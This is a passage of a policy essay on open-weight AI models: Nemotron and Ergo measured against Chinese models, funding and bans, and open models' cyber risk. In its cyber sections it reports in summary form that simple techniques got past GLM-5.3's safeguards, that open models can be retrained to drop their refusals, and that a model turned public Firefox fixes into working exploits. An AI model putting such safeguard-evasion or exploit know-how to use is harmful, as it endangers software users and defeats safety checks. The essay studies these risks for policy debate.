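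Nemotron 3 Ultra came last among the open models on all 12 tests. Scores this low can mean a tester set a model up badly, but Ultra also scored only 3.0 on the independent leaderboard. Amazon did not include the newer Nemotron 3.5 Super, which would have done better. In Nvidia's tests, 3.5 Super scored 24.6% on DeepSWE, or 34.5% when it made several attempts in parallel and checked its own work. Even the higher score is below Beam's, though the two companies may have run the test differently.

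Ergo's success is also awkward for Nvidia because Nvidia hoped that open models would keep developers on its hardware, and the best American one now runs fastest on a competitor's. Amazon optimized Ergo for its own Trainium chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easy the model would be to run elsewhere at first. On Amazon's service, the standard version produces more than 400 tokens per second. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a preview version on newer Amazon chips reaches 2,200.

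### How many months behind?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, expresses the gap in days. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the open-weight model's score.
2. Find the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.
3. Count the days from then to the date of interest.

For a model m on day t, the lag is

lag(m, t) = t − min{ s : F(s) ≥ score(m) }

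where F(s) is the best score of any public closed model on day s. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Raschka did not use the better-known Intelligence Index because its tests change between versions.

| Model | Score | First closed model to match it | Lag at release | Lag on December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
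| Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A model's lag grows by one day with each day that passes, so Kimi's went from two months to three even though the model got no worse. By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. The best American open model was therefore further behind the closed ones in December 2026 than Llama was at its release.

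Raschka's figures put the Chinese and American leaders about three months apart, but that is the time between two Anthropic releases. A more direct comparison puts the American leader between four weeks and four months behind the Chinese one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out, which Moonshot had planned for late July, so a closed model had matched its score by late April. No closed model matched Ergo's score until June, so Ergo scores higher than Kimi K3. Chinese open models must have passed Ergo's level between the release of Kimi K3 and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

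Other estimates of the Chinese lag behind closed models differ. A Mozilla report in September put it at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, while the American government's testers had found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in May. Some of the difference is due to newer models and some to the choice of tests. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, 77.9 to 75.2, but scored 35.7 to Fable's 70.2 on a new test of scientific work at the command line. Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring every model with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Raschka also counts only public models, and the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

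### Nvidia or a group?

By December the Western counterweight was a group of companies, and Nvidia was not its strongest member. Lambert, who in March had put his hope in a range of organizations, was closer to right than those who expected one company to lead. A group is safer for users, because if Nvidia had been the only serious supplier, Huang's brief resignation in November could have threatened the whole effort. Amazon released the best American model less than three weeks later.

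Nvidia still has a role that the others do not fill. It published Ultra's training data, recipes and reinforcement learning environments under a permissive license, while Meta released mainly weights, with restrictions. Nvidia's small models are also fast and cheap. But most of the group is very new to open-weight releases. Reflection and Amazon had released one model each, and a change of strategy like Meta's in 2025 would be enough to shrink the group again.

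### Who uses Nemotron?

The little evidence on Nemotron's use since March suggests that it remained far behind Qwen. Nemotron models had about 31 million downloads on Hugging Face by late March, against 942 million for Qwen. In August Alibaba said that its open models had passed three billion downloads in six months, according to Tao. That averages about 500 million a month, over three times Qwen's February rate on Hugging Face. The figure is Alibaba's own and may include other sites, but even a tenth of it would mean more downloads each month than Nemotron had received in total by late March.

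Nvidia's models have the support needed for wide use. Several hosting companies offer Ultra, at a median price of $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens, and Perplexity offers it to paying subscribers. By mid-October the software company Unsloth had converted another new model, the 74-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, into a format for personal computers (Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*). None of this shows how many people use the models. Fireworks, one of the larger hosts of AI models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled in March, but that total is not broken down by model.

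Chinese models have more impressive known customers than Nemotron. Tao cites a Bloomberg report that Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had adopted Chinese models on local servers. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen for its latest regional model, and Malaysia's communications ministry runs a DeepSeek model. Global Times has an interest in choosing flattering examples, but nothing similar has turned up for Nemotron beyond Perplexity, a coalition member, and small projects such as Jupiter-N. DoorDash is also an Nvidia customer, but for Kumo, a set of tools and models that make predictions from tables of data.

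Lambert writes that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones with the same performance and size, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. If that holds, Nemotron 4 could win many of Qwen's and Kimi's users just by matching those models at its own size. Nemotron 3 Super did not test this because it was six points behind the Qwen model of its size.

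## Should governments fund Western open models or restrict Chinese ones?

In March 2026 Lambert concluded from Nvidia's plans that the US government should help pay for open models too. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees asked for American open models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal work and sensitive infrastructure. Public money makes the most sense for fully open models, which few companies have a reason to make, and less sense for the large models that Amazon and Nvidia already pay for. A ban on Chinese models is reasonable where a hidden flaw could do serious harm, but an economy-wide ban would be hard to enforce. For governments outside the United States, relying on an American supplier has the drawback of exposing them to American policy.

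### The ATOM Project's plan

Lambert had proposed a national effort in August 2025. *Towards American Truly Open Models*, his founding text for the ATOM Project, published on Interconnects, recommends that the United States maintain at least one lab with 10,000 or more leading chips for training open models. At the time, he counted five Chinese labs whose open models matched or beat the best American one, and compared Meta to a lone runner racing against a team.

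Lambert wanted models of 200 to 600 billion parameters or more to compete at the top, and smaller ones, including some that could run on a phone. Ideally, each would come with its training data, code and intermediate versions. Teams of fifty to a few hundred people would build the models at several centers and deliver the first within 6 to 12 months. Companies, philanthropists and federal agencies would share the cost, though he did not say how much each should pay.

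His main condition was that the chips stay together. He argued that spreading the same number over many small projects would not produce a leading model, because no single project could train anything big enough. He therefore thought the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives many researchers access to computing and data, was useful but insufficient.

According to Slashdot, Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 top chips would cost at least $100 million. That is $10,000 per chip, less than the purchase price, so he probably meant renting them for some months.

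This budget soon looked small. In early March 2026, Lambert said in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that Ai2 had a budget on the order of $100 million and could train "decent models", but that his own work there was "totally falling behind the frontier". Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra later came close to what he had asked for in 2025, but within four months it had fallen far behind the Chinese models. A lab built to the original ATOM plan would now be valuable mainly to researchers, and would need far more money to compete with Kimi.

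Lambert was also less sure about the government's role than his policy suggests. He told Ball he did not know whether the government could bring about an alternative to the closed labs, and he would not advocate a Manhattan Project for one.

### What Washington already supports

The Trump administration endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Dean Ball, then a White House adviser, worked on the draft, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The plan calls for "leading open models founded on American values" because startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can use them with data they cannot send to outside providers, and academics need them for research. It also says open models have strategic value because they could become global standards.

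Under the plan, each developer chooses between open and closed models, and the government's role is only to create a supportive environment. Its proposals include a better market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts, and more support for the National AI Research Resource. It does not set aside money to train a model. Lambert welcomed the plan's vision but wrote that the country was still far from supporting it with actual models.

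The following month, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia agreed to give Ai2 $152 million, about half from each, to build open models for science. Nvidia linked the project to the Action Plan. Ai2 pledged to make the results available to researchers at little or no cost.

The federal half, $75 million, is less than Lambert's minimum for chips alone, and about what Nvidia spent on research every day and a half in fiscal 2026. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

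### If Nvidia pays, is public money needed?

Public grants of this size would add little to the supply of large open-weight models. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for Poolside's technology, 80 times the foundation's contribution to Ai2. Amazon, Meta, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab all released large models in 2026 without a public program funding them. A government that funded another might mostly be paying for work companies would have done anyway.

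Companies have good reason not to make their models fully open, since competitors can use what they release as well as anyone. Even Nvidia, which comes closer than other large companies, keeps some data and all intermediate versions private. The benefits of full openness go to people who pay nothing, such as graduate students studying how a model acquires a skill, and governments often fund basic research for the same reason. As an example of what happens without such funding, Lambert says American researchers did much of their early work on reinforcement learning for reasoning with Qwen models because those gave the best results.

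Chinese labs could also download everything that Western governments pay to have openly released. Lambert argues that the country that builds an open technology still gains more than those who copy it, because researchers learn its tools and extend its methods. Llama is a mixed precedent, since it made Meta the center of open research for two years but also gave many Chinese labs their start.

Reliance on one company strengthens the case for public money. When Huang's brief resignation in November put Nvidia's funding for open models in doubt, nobody else was paying for releases as complete on a similar scale. The grant to Ai2 offers only partial protection against losing that funding because Nvidia provides half of the grant.

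Public money is not especially reliable either. A new administration can cancel a program, and officials could start testing a model's answers for "American values". Lambert and Ball therefore discussed other sources. Lambert thought a rich donor was the most likely source in the near term, followed perhaps by a group of large companies that each contribute a few million dollars. Ball added pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest money on behalf of states. Yann LeCun, the French AI researcher, expects a global consortium to build open models eventually. Ball thinks that would be a bad outcome, and Lambert worries that the consortium's AI would be worse.

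The House chairs asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story. Agencies that bought hosting and support would give developers income, which is what open models most lack. But they would also have to use a weaker model whenever the best open one was Chinese. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, which made that disadvantage much smaller.

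### What the House chairs found

The government had considered restrictions well before the chairs published their report. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department weighed adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List in 2025. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, officials also discussed issuing security warnings and limiting government purchasing. Fortune reported that another idea was to make companies guarantee the security of any Chinese model they used and accept liability for a breach.

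Amazon could still test GLM-5.3 in December 2026, although its developer, Z.ai, had been on the Entity List since January 2025. This casts doubt on the suggestion, in the article on the Entity List, that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a lab's technology.

The fullest argument for restrictions came on November 20 from Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In the foreword to their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

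The chairs studied three companies through documents, written answers and briefings. The table's details come from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Qwen | About 80,000 customer-support interactions a day, and summaries of about 250,000 cases and calls |
| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | A base model from Moonshot | The foundation of Composer 2, its flagship coding model |
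| DoorDash | 25 model families | Each cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving |

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law, and the chairs call them illustrative examples. Cursor's choice is embarrassing for Nvidia because Cursor belongs to the Nemotron Coalition.

Three companies are too few to show how common such use is. Closed models dominated in surveys from 2025, but other evidence has changed since then. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) cites OpenRouter data for August in which open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of tokens requested from the United States, though OpenRouter's customers are still not typical.

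The chairs made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- an American open-weight AI initiative
- a standard for recording where a model came from
- an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product
- a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
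- systematic testing of Chinese models

The bar would also cover the government's own systems, with a narrow process for exceptions. It would not stop a company with no such work from using Qwen.

### Is a Chinese model like a Huawei router?

The comparison with Huawei is more useful as a warning about how quickly cheap technology can spread than as an estimate of what removing it would cost. Carriers had to send people to replace equipment on towers, while a software company can often change models by editing a few settings and repeating its tests. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

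A network supplier usually keeps some access to its equipment because it maintains the equipment and sends software updates. A downloaded model does not contact its maker unless someone builds software that makes it do so. Airbnb runs Qwen through service providers based in the United States, so banning the model would not bring any data back from China.

Huang made this point in July, when he called it a "misconception" that Chinese models could serve as a backdoor and said that users could download them and customize their guardrails. His answer does not address flaws from training. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company could run such a model on a machine with no internet connection and still put the insecure code into its product.

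That is a reason to test models and check their output, whatever country they come from. But tests can miss a flaw that appears only under rare conditions, and such a flaw would do more harm at a power company than in an app that summarizes restaurant reviews. A government can reasonably exclude suppliers it distrusts from work where an undetected flaw would matter most. The chairs' proposal roughly does this for infrastructure. It goes further for federal contractors, who presumably could not use Qwen even to sort invoices.

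### The cost and the enforcement problem

Companies chose these models mostly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The heads of Coinbase and the AI startup Lindy are among those who have publicly praised the savings, according to Slashdot. In July, the committee chairs themselves acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customization.

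A broad ban on Chinese models would hurt startups more than Airbnb, which can afford to rebuild its support system. Some startups would switch to Ergo or Inkling, and others would pay OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies had lobbied Washington against Chinese models, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). A ban meant to help American open models could shift much of the business to closed ones.

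Supporters of restriction reply that American open models are scarce because of Chinese ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, argues that the spread of Chinese models among American firms is displacing American open-source developers. Free models this good do make it harder for a startup like Reflection to earn money. But they don't explain why Meta and OpenAI held back their best models, which they did to protect their own businesses. Nor did they stop Amazon from entering the market when Chinese models were at their strongest.

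A bar on Chinese models would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can fine-tune one, rename it and put it in a product. The public learned what Composer 2 was built on only after an independent developer identified the base model. If a government agency bought a coding tool like that, the agency and the contractor using it might not know it contained a Chinese model. The origin standard and the bill of materials are meant to solve this, so the government would need both before it could enforce a bar fairly. Both would still depend on suppliers reporting honestly.

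Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese-developed model. Composer 2 would presumably count, because it started from Moonshot's weights. So would the Qwen-based grading model that Nvidia published with Nemotron 3 Super. Super is a harder case, because its only Chinese input is some training text generated by Chinese models. A definition that covered training data could exclude Nvidia's models from federal work, but one that covered only weights would let in any slant or insecure habits a model had picked up from such text.

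The administration has considered a milder rule. In *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would cost little and tell customers something they cannot now find out. It would be more useful if companies also had to say where the model runs and what it does, since a bare label would not distinguish Airbnb's locally hosted Qwen from an app that sends its users' messages to a server in China.

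Two of the chairs' complaints need different remedies. American security agencies reported in September that six leading Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect American models' outputs and copy their abilities on a large scale. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that fraudulent access and chip smuggling have nothing to do with open weights as such. The government can punish both without dictating which models companies such as DoorDash run, although a smaller American market would make the copying somewhat less rewarding.

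The other complaint is about supply. The chairs point out that some Chinese licenses now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing does limit access, an American ban on those models will make little difference, and companies will need a replacement either way. Uren reads the report as a case for building a domestic alternative first, because American firms will keep turning to China without one. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests another way to encourage a domestic alternative: a legal safe harbor for open weights, which would protect developers from some liability.

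### What Huang's letter asked for

On July 24, four days after reports of a revived push to ban Chinese models, Huang used his first post on X to promote Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia signed it with 24 other organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed.

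The signatories made four main requests of policymakers:

1. Expand access to computing power for startups and researchers.
2. Invest in shared training assets, such as datasets, tools and tests.
3. Avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.
4. Address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted rules, and leave ordinary distillation alone.

They accepted that nobody can control weights after release, but argued that defenders need capable models too and that outsiders can find flaws in open ones.

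Each request also suits Nvidia. Public spending on computing would largely go to its chips, and a broad rule against distillation would hurt the company because it trains its models on other models' output. The first two requests would spread help over many users, as the National AI Research Resource does, while Lambert wanted to concentrate it in a few labs. Spreading the help would let more people experiment, but it would not produce another large model to compete with the signatories' models.

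Because the letter never mentions China, it can be read as a defense of American open models, of Chinese ones, or of both. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reads it as a defense of the Chinese models that the administration was about to act against. Huang had given some grounds for this reading three days earlier, when he called Chinese models "excellent" and told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. But a rule against publishing powerful weights would stop Nvidia and Reflection as well as any Chinese lab it could be enforced against, so American developers had reason to oppose it whatever they thought of Kimi.

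The same interview weakens the idea of Nvidia as a counterweight, because a company trying to replace Chinese models would normally welcome limits on them.

### Open models as insurance against governments

Ball's argument in March started from a different danger. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and threatened to stop military contractors from dealing with the company. Ball and Lambert strongly opposed the decision. Ball said that if the government carried out the threat in full, Nvidia could not sell chips to Anthropic and Amazon could not sell it cloud services, though he did not think the government had that power.

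Ball expects people to depend on advanced AI for much of what they say and do, and governments to want control over it, partly for legitimate security reasons and partly to protect their own power. Closed models make this easy because governments can pressure the company that runs the service. People who already have a model's weights don't depend on such a company. Ball calls open weights the "insurance policy" in this conflict.

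The policy would not benefit everyone. Lambert estimated that running a very large model well could take 80 servers and $100,000 a day, plus the surrounding software that makes a system like Claude useful. He and Ball also expected the gap between closed and open models to grow for some years. Ball was optimistic about open models in the long run but fairly pessimistic about the next five years. He joined OpenAI later in 2026 and now has a commercial interest in closed models, but he made this argument before the move.

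If Ball is right, public funding is less contradictory than it might seem. Officials who dislike what people do with a government-funded model could end the program, but they could not take back the weights. Restrictions fit Ball's argument badly, because barring Chinese models from ordinary commerce would remove the open models Washington has least influence over and leave American ones, whose makers need Washington's goodwill. Nvidia needs that goodwill more than most, for export licenses and for Huang's own security troubles.

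### Does an American supplier help Europe, India or Japan?

Ball told Lambert that foreign governments already distrusted closed American models. They feared, for example, that an American president angry with Brazil could switch off public services that run on those models. The fear had become more concrete by June, when Washington was limiting who could use some of the newest models. In a passage Willison quoted, Ball warned that American data centers depend on a global market and that nobody builds them to serve 100 approved companies.

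Open weights remove part of this risk. The table assumes that a ministry in Tokyo or Delhi runs every model except the closed one on its own servers.

| Model | Who could cut off the current version? | Who could withhold the next one? |
|---|---|---|
| A closed American model | Its maker or Washington | Its maker or Washington |
| Nemotron | Nobody | Nvidia or Washington |
| Qwen | Nobody | Alibaba or Beijing |
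| Mistral's open models | Nobody | Mistral or Paris |

For such a ministry, Nemotron and Qwen carry the same kind of supply risk. Japan relies on the United States for its defense, so it has good reason to trust Washington more than Beijing. India may prefer not to depend on either. Japan and India would both be safer using models from more than one country, and Nemotron helps with that even if they do not regard it as a counterweight to China.

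Chips are harder to replace than model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The limits exempted Japan and 17 other allies, but not India, Poland or Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. Its own November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to five other countries, including Brazil. A government that downloads Nemotron can keep running it on its existing servers, but may need American permission to buy more.

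Nvidia sells governments the idea of "sovereign AI", in which a country runs models adapted to its own language and laws in data centers on its own soil. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August 2025 that the company expected more than $20 billion from such customers that fiscal year. Nemotron makes the offer more attractive, since a country can inspect most of the training data and adapt the model cheaply, as Locai did for Britain. The country controls the model's behavior and the data it handles, but the hardware comes from one American company.

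Mistral gives Europe more independence than this because it has its own large open-weight models. But it runs on Nvidia's chips, and under the coalition's plan it will train the joint base model on Nvidia's cloud service, which shows how difficult full independence is.

Mistral also signed Huang's letter, which lists "American sovereignty and prosperity" among the benefits of open weights. StorageNewsletter's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) found the case persuasive in many respects but criticized its "distinctly US-centric perspective". A European official could accept every technical argument in the letter and conclude that Europe should fund its own models.

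Some countries are already building their own models. Lambert mentioned a university-based institute in the United Arab Emirates, whose models he expected to be pretty good, and a Swiss project that he thought was doing well despite high staff turnover and the slow pace of working as a consortium. He expects such efforts to release open models, because a closed model worse than ChatGPT would give its country no influence. None of these models is likely to match Kimi soon, but a public service that translates forms or answers tax questions may not need one that strong. It could keep a locally made model as a fallback and use a stronger foreign one day to day.

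## Does competing through open weights make AI less safe?

A new open-weight model makes AI less safe mainly when it is better at something dangerous than any model people can already download. Nvidia's releases up to December 2026 probably did little harm in this way, because stronger Chinese models were available. But a Western counterweight is supposed to catch up with those models, and a Western lab that overtook them could no longer argue that its release added nothing new.

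### Why is misuse harder to prevent?

A company with a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users send and shut down their accounts. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals remain when people download a model, and *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. A company cannot take back weights it has released. Its license can penalize users who weaken the guardrails, as Nvidia's did for a time, but criminals will ignore it.

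Some open-weight models rarely refuse harmful requests in the first place. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

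Anthropic tested the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this result, but the outside tests of GLM-5.2 make it believable.

Supporters of open weights reply that closed models carry risks too. In the July open letter that Nvidia promoted, they argue that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the letter's signatories by August, including Amazon and OpenAI, which signed late. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that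 they keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July, users of a closed model unintentionally launched a serious cyberattack, and other closed models failed to help stop it because their guardrails flagged the defensive work as suspicious. An open-weight model did help, according to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI. This is a single incident, and a closed lab could fix the problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, but a small company under attack might not get that access in time.

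### The dispute over Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

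Neither of these warnings asked for limits on open weights, but others concluded that limits were needed. The Substack writer readsfast (2026) accepted that open models should exist but argued that frontier models, the most capable ones, should not be open. The security writer Joshua Saxe had suggested that the danger was bounded because there is only so much demand for cyberattacks. readsfast answered that demand depends on supply, so cheaper attacks could mean more of them. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks, including cyber threats, if it lets anyone publish any model they like as long as it is open.

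Lambert replied to the April warnings within two days, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He summarized the case against open weights as a claim about timing, that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready before an open-weight Mythos arrived. He thought people were turning several unknowns into one broad policy, which could leave defenders less prepared. He gave these reasons:

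- Similar fears had come and gone when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and released GPT-4 in 2023.
- An open model might match closed ones at general work without matching them at hacking, or the reverse, so a policy should address the specific skill.
- Weights alone are not enough. An attacker also needs good software around the model and the chips to run it. Lambert guessed that a model of eight trillion parameters would need about 100 H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day.
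- If only Anthropic and its partners can use such a model, the world has to trust one private company's judgment about the security of essential infrastructure.
- A country that bans open models loses its influence over them, because developers elsewhere will continue.

Lambert wrote that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights becomes morally grey, and suggested finding ways to monitor particular dangerous abilities and, if necessary, regulate them. His position is closer to readsfast's than the title of his essay suggests. They disagreed mostly about whether Mythos had reached the line.

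In July, Saxe (2026) went further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that restrictions make everyone less safe because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Saxe added that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization and have little reason to use a closed model whose maker is watching. Saxe also wanted American labs to publish more open weights. The argument's weak point is that the average defender is not a software company with thousands of chips. A hospital that installs updates late, for example, gains little from its supplier's ability to find flaws.

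### What happened next

In the spring, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he did not expect an open-weight Mythos that year. But in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to have crossed the Mythos threshold. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had held the weights back for a time because of the cyber risk.

The disaster had still not happened by late October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his claim from a few weeks earlier that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Since then, there had been a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called Black October, and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert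 said he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for such an expensive and difficult period.

Neither side can claim much from this yet. Defenders report many of the flaws that become public, so a surge in disclosures partly means they are doing their job. Known attacks are also hard to trace to a particular model. And two or three months is a short time to judge a model that criminals can keep using for years.

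### How long do defenders have?

The research group Epoch AI published an estimate on October 16. Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the estimate used the same kind of calculation as Raschka's, but with an index of cyber ability. On that index, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

It is less clear how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos. Counting back six or seven months from its August release gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. GLM-5.3 would then be weaker than Lambert and Anthropic suggest. Counting back from the date of the estimate instead gives March or April, which fits their view.

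The UK AI Security Institute measured a slightly shorter delay in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. So defenders probably have about half a year before open models match the cyber capabilities of new closed models, and perhaps less in future.

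They can do a lot in that time. Partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects people only after someone writes a fix, the maker ships it and users install it.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines one weak point in this process. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before the updates reach users. In the paper's experiments, GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out the original flaws and build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert notes that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious web page.

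Delaying the release of GLM-5.3 would not have solved this problem, because every new fix opens the same gap until users receive the update. Software makers have to close that gap by shipping updates faster. Delay helps more with old flaws, which defenders can find and permanently remove before attackers have the tools to look for them. Delay helps less in biology, where there is no equivalent of sending everyone a software update.

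### Would Chinese labs release the same thing anyway?

The usual defense of releasing Western open-weight models is that withholding them achieves little while Chinese labs publish equally strong ones. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (June 2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments could no longer restrict AI's hacking abilities to benign users.

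The defense works well for Nemotron so far. An attacker who wants the most capable downloadable model has little reason to choose Nvidia's over Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, and GLM-5.3 has weak safeguards. If Nvidia had withheld Nemotron 3 Ultra, companies that refuse to use Chinese models would have lost the most. By the same reasoning, though, a Western model with better safeguards does not reduce misuse much, because criminals can keep using GLM-5.3. It does give honest users a safer product.

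The defense fails if the Western model would be the strongest available. If Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, attackers would have had them more than four months before GLM-5.3, and defenders would have lost most of their head start. The harm of such a release depends on how much sooner attackers gain an ability they would eventually have had anyway. A Western lab could take the lead without an extraordinary improvement, since Amazon's Ergo was close to Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison.

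A model's general ranking can also be a misleading guide to how dangerous it is. In July, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, then one of the strongest open-weight models in the world, 41 hacking tasks called ExploitBench. Kimi never managed to run its own code on the target, the most severe result, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. A Western model could therefore trail Kimi overall and still be the most dangerous one available to download, if its developer had trained it heavily for security work.

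Nvidia should take that possibility seriously because it wants its models to be good at programming. Lambert guessed in April that a lab could get most of the hacking ability by training a model to be superhuman at coding. Z.ai was trying to build a better coding agent, and the resulting model was also very good at finding security flaws, though Z.ai had added some training data for finding them. Nvidia also trained Nemotron 3.5 Super heavily on software work. That model was well below the leading ones, but Nemotron 4 is supposed to be much stronger.

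One of Lambert's reassurances was that very large models cost too much for most criminals to run. Nvidia specializes in making models cheaper to run, and a model no more capable than GLM-5.3 but several times faster would let an attacker try more targets for the same money. Defenders would benefit in the same way, so it is hard to say who would gain more.

The defense also assumes that Chinese labs will publish their models regardless of what Western labs do. Z.ai's delay shows that at least one Chinese lab worries about cyber risk. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon tighten its rules on such models. If it did, a Western lab that kept releasing its best work could become the main source of the danger it had blamed on China. Western restraint might also make Chinese restraint easier, since each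 side would worry less about losing users to the other. But the two sides have no agreement to hold back, and if one lab stopped alone, the main effect would be that it lost customers.

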